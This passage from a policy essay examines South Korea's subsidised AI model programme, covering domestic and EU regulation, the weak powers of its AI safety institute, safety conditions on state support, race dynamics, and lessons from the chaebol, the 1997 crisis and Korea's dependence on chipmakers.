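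The European Union's AI Act could do the same for AI. *EU AI Act Enforcement Begins* (Lee Na-yeon and Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026) reports that the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies must also tell users when they are talking to a chatbot. But the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those on AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, expects little immediate effect on Korean companies because they have been preparing for similar rules at home. An executive at a Korean AI company thinks exporters will face more paperwork but may gain credibility from it.

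Other governments are following. Kim Dong-won reports that New York has begun registering companies under an AI safety law that takes effect in 2027, and that Australia plans to require risk assessments and incident reports.

These laws apply to a model only when its developer offers it in those places. A company can skip Europe when it launches a model much more easily than Hyundai could have skipped the United States, and Korea's subsidised developers still seem to have few foreign customers. Their largest early market may be the free service the Korean government is paying for. For now, the safety of their models depends mostly on Korean rules.

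### Who enforces the Korean rules

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the OECD, it merged 19 bills and combines a safety institute with support for the industry. The science ministry enforces the Act and also runs the model contest. Amendments that took effect in July added more promotional measures, including help for public bodies adopting AI.

The Act requires developers to label AI-generated content and sets extra requirements for AI that affects important decisions, such as those in medicine and energy. Yoon Hyun-sung (2026) explains in *A Second Look at Korea's AI Basic Act* that the strictest rules apply only to models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, use the most advanced technology, and could severely harm basic rights. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and monitor the systems continuously.

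The contest's models probably fall below that threshold. Each team has about 1,000 processors, each of which can do at most about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the low precision that some training uses. Running at full speed for six months, they would do about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations. Training usually achieves well under half of that speed, so the total would be perhaps 1 to 3 × 10²⁵. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth of the Korean threshold, so a Korean contest model could face Europe's strictest rules for general-purpose models while escaping Korea's. The frontier programme will have 10,000 newer processors, which could pass the Korean threshold in about four months even if they were no faster.

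The penalties are also small. The Act's largest fine is 30 million won, or about $22,000, which is less than a thousandth of six months' rent on one contest team's processors. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Amazon's cloud business has praised this approach of putting guidance before punishment, though it has an obvious interest in light rules (Shim Jae-min, 2026, *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act a Reference for Global Regulation*). The grace period is due to end in January 2027, and ETNews reports that the employers' federation has asked the government to extend it because the detailed standards are not ready. The newspaper Busan Ilbo reports that another business group wants 19 changes to the Act.

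A grace period is reasonable while companies learn new rules. It becomes a subsidy if the government keeps extending it for an industry that it is also promoting. Some members of parliament want to go further than the Act. *Ten or So Amendments to the AI Basic Act* (An Se-jun, 2026) describes an opposition bill, introduced in August, that would let the state designate and supervise models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the present law has no adequate system for this.

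### Where the safety institutes sit

The Korean AI safety institute opened in November 2024 as part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, the public laboratory that coordinated Korea's memory-chip consortium in 1986. The laboratory reports to the science ministry. Other governments have made similar choices.

| Body | Where it sits | Its own power over AI models |
|---|---|---|
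| Korea's AI Safety Institute | Public laboratory under the science ministry | Tests and advises |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Promotion agency under the economy ministry | Writes guidance |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | Tests by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Tests by agreement |
| EU AI Office | European Commission's digital department | Enforces the law, with fines |

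The Japanese agency also invests in the chipmaker Rapidus. In July 2026 Japan's AI Safety Institute issued version 1.20 of its guide to safety evaluation, which helps companies that want to test their systems but does not require testing. The EU's office has real powers, although its parent department also promotes AI.

Kim Myung-joo says that the Korean institute supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it. The institute does not license or stop releases. Developers do not have to give it access to their models, and Kim Myung-joo told Kim Dong-won that getting access before release is now a main task. The institute also wants the government to build a test site cut off from outside networks, so that a dangerous model cannot damage other systems during a test.

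The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, but at first it published little beyond their names and the kinds of test. According to Lee Na-yeon, people in the industry suspect that it was reluctant to reveal how far Korea's national models lagged behind foreign ones. If they are right, the institute was protecting the ministry's industrial policy, but the only evidence is their suspicion, and companies often ask testers to keep results private. In June 2026 the institute published its first detailed report, a joint study with Singapore, which found that AI agents could do a job well and still mishandle sensitive data. The report did not name the models. Kim promised to publish future results in full where possible, but companies can refuse.

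### Does the model contest score safety?

The institute has tested the models in the national contest, but the published scoring has no separate mark for safety. Seo Hyo-bin lists the nine tests in the foreign index that the ministry used in the second round. One checks how often a model invents facts, and the others measure skills such as coding, physics and handling banking tasks. The experts may have given some credit for safety, since the ministry praised LG for managing risk. But their marks counted toward a total, so a model could make up for poor safety with better performance elsewhere.

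The ministry's choice of a company to build a cybersecurity model raises the same question more sharply, because a model that finds weaknesses to repair them can also help an attacker. In September 2026 Naver Cloud's consortium beat SK Telecom's and won the use of up to 256 B200 processors for ten months. The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026) reports that the ministry praised the consortium's partnerships, technology and development strategy, among other factors, but the factors it named did not include a plan to prevent misuse.

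The frontier programme's stated aim, to match the best Chinese open models, is again about capability. The ministry could still add a safety condition when it calls for applicants, which would be easier than adding one later.

### Making support conditional on safety

Governments already attach conditions unrelated to sales when they support companies. The American CHIPS Act bars grant recipients from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and the government can reclaim the money if they do. When the United States approved sales of advanced processors to Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN in 2025, it required security measures and regular reports. These rules protect technology from rivals and thieves, but they do not cover the harm an AI model might do to the public.

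A closer precedent comes from biology, where the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in 1976 for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A university that receives NIH money for such work must follow the guidelines in all its experiments of this kind, including those funded by others, and set up a committee to review the risks. It can lose its funding if it breaks the rules. Many private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. This worked partly because the NIH wanted good research in general and did not depend on any one laboratory, whereas a government with a single national champion depends on that company.

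India's AI mission shows how small a share safety can get without such conditions. Its original budget gave about 4,560 crore rupees to computing power and 20 crore (about $2 million) to "safe and trusted AI", or 0.2 per cent of the total. Safety research costs less than processors, so its share should be well below half, but $2 million would not pay for much testing of several large models.

Of Korea's support for AI, public purchasing comes closest to carrying a safety condition. According to the OECD, the country's procurement service is developing criteria for AI products that cover reliability, transparency and risk management as well as performance. The government could go further with subsidised developers. Because it pays for their processors, it could require them to give the safety institute access to their models before release, which the institute cannot demand from other developers.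 It could also withhold the next six months of computing from a team that fails, though that threat would be much weaker against a frontier company in which the state held shares.

### Do national programmes speed up a race?

Korea could hold its rival teams to the same pass mark for safety, but no authority can impose one on developers in different countries. If only Korea required 20 days of safety testing, its teams would lose ground to foreign rivals. Each government may therefore require less testing, and every new national programme adds another competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins and skimping on safety increases a team's chances. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can letting teams see each other's progress. The model assumes that winning matters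 enormously and that teams cannot make binding agreements, so it explains how the danger could arise but does not estimate how large it is.

Officials and companies cite competition with rivals to justify delaying safety measures. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that developers pause for outside safety checks whenever their models reached certain levels of ability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who supported slowing down. President Trump objected because of competition with China, as Yoon recounts.

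Korea's national AI strategy committee discussed the proposal at a seminar on 1 October. According to Seo Hyo-bin, Kim Sung-hoon, whose company Upstage is one of the three teams left in the contest, argued that slowing down in Korea would make the gap with foreign companies permanent. He wanted Korea to develop self-improving AI first and then consider safeguards in line with the rest of the world. Ha Jung-woo, the committee's vice-chairman, said Korea needed safe frontier AI to join the world's top three AI powers. Joining the top three is also the vision of South Korea's *AI action plan* (2026). Its twelve strategic areas include models, talent, defence and regulatory reform, but none has safety in its title.

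There is much less evidence that programmes like Korea's make the leaders move faster. Korea's whole frontier programme is worth about 0.5 per cent of what the largest cloud companies expect to spend on AI in 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have more reason to watch each other than to watch Korea. Followers are more likely to add to the danger by releasing open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. National programmes also give politicians in the leading countries an argument against regulation, though American politicians base theirs on China and would have it without Korea's programme.

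A national programme can also make a country better at judging AI. At the same seminar Lee Han-wool, an executive at the AI security company AIM Intelligence, said that Korea needed to be able to assess and control models independently while pursuing international cooperation. Engineers who have trained a large model are better placed to find faults in a foreign one, and outside safety checks of the kind Amodei proposed would need such people. A government could put them to work now rather than wait for its companies to catch up, which may never happen.

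## Does state support leave a few firms in control?

A national programme that succeeds may make its winners too important for the government to discipline. South Korea's policy loans helped build some of the world's best manufacturers, but they also encouraged the chaebol to borrow so heavily that by 1997 the failure of these firms could bring down the banks.

### How cheap credit built the chaebol

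The Korean government lent cheaply to the chaebol, the country's conglomerates, and pushed them to develop their own technology, according to *Engineering Economy* (2026), a paper on how middle-income countries become rich. Turkey's large holding companies got their technology from foreign joint-venture partners and had little reason to do research. *All in the family*, an article on the chaebol, describes Park's government as assigning industries to companies in the 1970s, with cars going to Hyundai and electronics to Samsung. But both groups had entered those industries in the late 1960s, so in these cases the government was backing choices the companies had already made.

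The groups grew much faster than the economy. The value added by the 46 largest rose from about 10 per cent of national output in 1973 to 17 per cent in 1978. Amsden calculated that the combined sales of the ten largest rose from 15 per cent of national output in 1974 to 67 per cent in 1984, but sales exaggerate the groups' share of the economy because they include the cost of materials bought from others and from one another.

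Borrowing also kept the founding families in charge, because raising money by selling shares would have gradually given votes to outsiders. The families extended their control by having the companies in a group buy one another's shares. In recent years, the families behind Korea's largest groups have directly owned about 4 per cent of the groups' shares but controlled about 60 per cent, including those held by their companies.

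### When size became protection

In 1972 many Korean firms could not repay informal lenders, who often charged more than 40 per cent a year. That August President Park froze the debts by emergency decree, giving borrowers three years before repayments began and five more to finish them, at about 16 per cent a year. Many of the lenders who lost out were ordinary savers. The chaebol learned that a government that needed their factories would protect them from their debts.

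At the end of 1997, Korea's thirty largest groups owed, on average, about five times as much as their owners had invested. A group with 100 billion won of its own and 500 billion won of loans has 600 billion won of assets. At an interest rate of 12 per cent, it must earn 60 billion won a year, or 10 per cent of its assets, to cover the interest. If its assets lose a sixth of their value, the owners lose their whole investment, and any further loss falls on the banks. The owners then have little to lose by borrowing for a risky new factory, and the banks have reason to keep lending to avoid admitting the loss.

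Hanbo, the fourteenth-largest group, had borrowed about $6 billion, mostly for a steelworks, when it collapsed in January 1997. Other groups followed, including the carmaker Kia in July. When the government took over Kia's debts in October, foreign lenders worried that it would take on many more. They were already pulling money out of Asia, and Korean banks relied on short-term foreign loans. In December the International Monetary Fund and others arranged a rescue of about $58 billion. The economy shrank by about 5 per cent in 1998.

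The economist Ha-Joon Chang and others argue that Korea got into trouble after it stopped coordinating investment and let its banks borrow freely abroad, so the crisis does not simply show that industrial policy failed. Hanbo got its loans through bribery, not by meeting a target. But Korean firms had learned to rely on debt under the earlier system. Taiwan's manufacturers owed less than their owners had invested, and its economy kept growing in 1998. Low corporate debt was only part of the reason, because Taiwan also had large foreign reserves.

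The Korean government then told the big groups to cut their debts to twice their equity by the end of 1999, and banned their companies from guaranteeing one another's loans. Daewoo, one of the largest groups, had kept borrowing through the crisis, partly from investors who assumed the government would never let it fail. It collapsed in 1999 owing more than $70 billion.

These reforms made the groups safer but did not shrink them. Hyundai bought Kia in 1998 and later acquired Hanbo's steelworks. The government also pressed the groups to swap businesses, and in 1999 Hyundai's chip company took over LG's, which cut the number of large Korean memory makers from three to two. The merged company, renamed Hynix, nearly failed in 2001, and its creditors, including state-owned banks, rescued it. The United States considered the rescue a subsidy and so put a 44 per cent duty on Hynix's chips. The SK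 group bought control of Hynix in 2012.

### Samsung's convictions and pardons

Political protection lasted longer than the debt. In 1996 a court convicted Samsung's chairman, Lee Kun-hee, of bribing a former president, Roh Tae-woo, and gave him a suspended sentence. The government pardoned Lee the next year. It pardoned him again after a 2008 conviction for tax evasion, so that he could help Korea bid for the Winter Olympics.

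In 2017 a court convicted his son, Lee Jae-yong, of bribing a confidante of President Park Geun-hye, Park Chung-hee's daughter. Prosecutors said Lee wanted the government's help to take control of the group, including the state pension fund's vote for a merger between two Samsung companies. He spent about a year and a half in prison. The government released him on parole in 2021 and pardoned him in 2022, saying the country needed him to help overcome an economic crisis. Courts later acquitted him of separate fraud charges over the merger.

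Korean prosecutors pursued both men, and Roh and Park Geun-hye also went to prison. But three pardons in one family suggest that people who lead companies the economy depends on get some leniency. These cases happened under elected governments, so democracy did not remove the problem Kang described under Park Chung-hee, when the state and a few large business groups could badly hurt each other.

### Why Taiwan also ended up with one giant

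Taiwan started new chipmakers instead of backing large business groups, yet one of those chipmakers, TSMC, came to dominate. *TSMC's Share Price Defies Expectations* (2026), from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, puts the company's share of world contract chipmaking at 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, about twelve times Samsung's.

TSMC bought two smaller competitors in 2000. In 2018 UMC, the older of the two companies that ITRI started, stopped trying to develop the most advanced processes because they had become too expensive. Each new generation costs billions of dollars to develop, no matter how many chips the company sells. A firm with more customers can spread that cost over more chips, and it learns faster by making more of them. Spreading support among smaller firms therefore delayed concentration but did not prevent it.

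Ownership is the clearer difference. No family controls TSMC, the Taiwanese government still owns about 6 per cent of it, and it does not own banks, newspapers or supermarkets. Such a dominant company can still influence a government, but its managers have no inheritance to protect, which was the motive in the Samsung case.

### Were Korea's largest firms good for the country?

Heavy debt and bribery do not show whether Koreans would have been better off with smaller firms. Choi, Levchenko and colleagues (2026) try to measure this in *Superstars or Supervillains?*. A firm can grow because it is unusually productive, which raises national output, or because it receives favours, which draw workers and capital away from better firms.

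Sales of the three largest firms in each manufacturing industry rose from about 10 per cent of all manufacturing output in 1972 to 29 per cent in 2011, while output per person grew nearly twelvefold.

To tell whether firms had grown through productivity or favours, they compared each firm's share of its industry's sales with its share of the workers and capital. A firm with 20 per cent of all three has probably grown because it is productive. A firm with 20 per cent of the sales but 35 per cent of the workers and capital can probably hire or borrow more cheaply than its rivals, as a subsidised firm can. Their model also allows for exports and for large firms' power to raise prices and hold down wages.

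VoxDev's *The role of large firms in South Korea's growth miracle* (2026), a summary by the researchers, reports that the top three firms in each industry were on average 2.3 times as productive as the rest in 1972 and 8.8 times in 2011. These firms had better access to capital during the heavy and chemical industry (HCI) drive, but had lost most of that advantage by the 1990s.

Choi and colleagues simulated a Korea in which the leading firms had grown only as fast as firms of similar age in the same industry.

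| Firms held to typical growth | Output per person in 2011 | Welfare, 1972–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Top three in each industry | 20.8% lower | 6.6% lower |
| Top three, productivity growth only | 18.1% lower | 4.9% lower |
| Samsung Electronics alone | about 7% lower | 1.2% lower |
| Hyundai Motor alone | 0.7% lower | 0.9% lower |

Samsung Electronics accounts for about a third of the effect on output. Welfare, which reflects what people consumed and how much they worked over the whole period, changes less because most of the gains came late. Without the exceptional growth of the leading firms, output per person would still have grown about ninefold.

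Choi and colleagues also tested the opposite explanation, that favours alone account for the rise of the largest firms. In an earlier version of the paper, Choi, Levchenko and colleagues (2024) found that if this were true, the top firms would have needed about 65 per cent of manufacturing workers and capital by 2011, when they actually had about 30 per cent. This is strong evidence against the simplest account of the chaebol, that they grew large only because of subsidies.

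The size of the gain is less certain because it depends on what other firms would have done. The main estimate assumes they would have performed exactly as they did. On that assumption, the loss of output in the earlier version was 18.9 per cent. The loss was 11 per cent if new firms had entered to take up the missing profits, and 3 per cent in an extreme case where other firms made up all of the lost productivity. If smaller firms learn from the leaders, the loss could be as high as 25 per cent.

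The model also takes productivity as given. Choi and Levchenko's earlier work suggests that the loans of the 1970s helped firms become more productive decades later, so some of the performance credited here to Samsung itself may have come from state support. The method also treats each company in a chaebol as a separate firm. If a group steers orders to one of its companies, that company may look more productive than it is.

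The model leaves out politics. One typical household owns every firm, so it does not matter who receives the profits or what they do with them. A pardon, a rigged merger or a finance minister's fear of letting a group fail would matter only if it affected output. The research supports tolerating large, productive firms, but it does not show that governments can do so safely.

### How much depends on three chipmakers

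A country can be heavily exposed to a firm, meaning that it suffers when the firm does, even if the firm has little market power. A firm has market power when it can raise prices because its customers cannot easily go elsewhere. South Korea is more exposed than ever to Samsung and SK Hynix, even though they compete hard with each other and with Micron.

| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in South Korea's exports | November 2026 | 51.8% |
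| Ten largest exporters in South Korea's exports | July–September 2026 | 60.9% |
| Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix in the value of Korea's main stock index | November 2026 | nearly half |
| TSMC in the value of Taiwan's stock market | November 2026 | about 41% |

The first figure comes from Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Chips had made up less than 30 per cent of exports a year earlier, and higher memory prices explain part of the rise. If chip exports fell back to their November 2025 level, Korea's total exports would drop by more than a third.

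Smaller firms have gained much less from the boom. In the third quarter of 2026 large companies' exports doubled from a year earlier, while those of small and medium-sized companies grew by about 11 per cent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's conglomerate exports double in Q3* (2026). The ten largest exporters' share had been 40.5 per cent a year before. The number of exporting firms barely changed, according to Jun's *Korea's export boom masks widening gap between large, small firms* (2026). Korea's industry minister has promised to narrow this gap and find sources of growth beyond chips, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026).

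Investors have already seen the danger of relying on a few firms. In June 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix made up about 60 per cent of the Korean index, while Nvidia and Apple made up about 20 per cent of the Nasdaq (Zhang, *Goldman Sachs Warns*). Doubts about AI spending then grew, and by late November the Korean index had fallen about 47 per cent from its peak, compared with 18 per cent for the Nasdaq. The two chipmakers accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the Korean index's loss (Choi Ji-won, 2026, *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market*).

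The Taiwanese site yam News valued TSMC at $1.79 trillion in early November, in a market worth $4.36 trillion. TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion equalled nearly a fifth of Taiwan's exports, although some of that revenue came from customers in Taiwan. Taiwan is therefore exposed to TSMC much as Korea is to its two memory makers, but TSMC also has market power because its customers have few other sources of advanced chips.

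### Who gains from Korea's AI programme

Korea's AI model contest drew fifteen applicants and will end with two winners. Two of the three teams still competing, SK Telecom and LG, belong to chaebol. Kan and colleagues report that people who tried the models in the second round knew which company had made each one, which may have helped the better-known companies.

The contest by itself gives its winners little market power, since Koreans can still use foreign models. The firms that supply the computers may gain more. In the first round, the government rented about 3,000 processors' worth of computing from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, two of the five contestants, and gave it to the other three. Naver lost its place in the contest but had already earned money by supplying computing for its rivals.

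The SK group has a stake at almost every stage. It owns SK Telecom, which is in the contest, and SK Hynix, whose memory goes into Nvidia's processors. It is also due to build 15 of the 18.4 gigawatts of data centres that Korea has planned for 2035. If another team wins, SK can still sell memory and computing. Nvidia is in a similar position, because more than four-fifths of the public money for the new frontier programme will buy its processors.

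These suppliers gain whichever team wins, but they all lose if AI spending falls, so Korea's AI programme adds to the country's exposure to the chip market. Robotics or medical software might still sell in a chip slump, but a half-empty data centre would lose money at the same time as SK Hynix.

The frontier programme also raises the question of who controls the technology. A company that runs a widely used AI model decides who may use it, what it refuses to do and what it tells people, even if the company earns little. Nam reports that the state may invest through a new company that would bring together Korea's leading model developers.

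The state's shares could give the public a say in how the company uses its model, as well as part of the profit. But a government that controls the country's main AI company could use the model to watch its opponents or influence what voters read. If the state gives up its votes, as the United States mostly did at Intel, it loses the power to prevent abuse by the managers. An independent body could hold the shares instead, with published rules on when it may vote. Korea has not yet settled the company's structure.

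### Several rivals or one joint company

One argument for pooling is that training a model takes a great deal of computing power. If the government split the programme's 10,000 processors equally among four teams, a training run that took three months on all of them would take each team a year. By then, leading developers would probably have replaced their models more than once. The teams would also repeat one another's experiments.

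Ryu, the vice-minister, says the companies in the contest told the ministry they could compete at the frontier only through such a programme. They may be right, but they also hoped to receive money from it.

Korea's chip industry provides the best argument for keeping rivals. When Samsung struggled to make AI memory that satisfied Nvidia, SK Hynix was already supplying Nvidia. In June 2026 SK Hynix overtook Samsung in market value, ending Samsung's 25 years as Korea's most valuable listed company (Jun 2026, *SK hynix overtakes Samsung in market value amid AI-driven chip boom*). Few people in 2001 would have chosen Hynix as the company to back. If the government had merged the memory makers into one, Korea might have missed much of the boom.

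The Chinese open models that the ministry wants to match also come from several competing companies. China has a much larger home market to support them, but Motif got close to matching them with 768 processors and $17 million from investors. Kan and colleagues fear that Motif may now have to leave Korea to find money.

Releasing a model's weights, which the contest already requires, also limits the developer's power because other companies can run and improve the model themselves. But the licence can restrict how they use it. Moonshot requires companies that earn more than $20 million a year from offering AI models as a service to negotiate before they sell access to its Kimi K3 model. A developer can also stop releasing new versions, leaving users with an ageing model. And running a large model still requires processors, so open weights do little to weaken the companies that own the data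 centres.

Companies can share computers without merging. The members of Korea's 1986 memory consortium developed a chip together and then competed to sell it. The government could likewise own the processors, let several teams use all of them in turn, and share the results of failed experiments. That would be slower than a single team working without interruption, and companies would try to hide their best ideas. But if one team failed or abused its position, the government could give that team's computing time to another.
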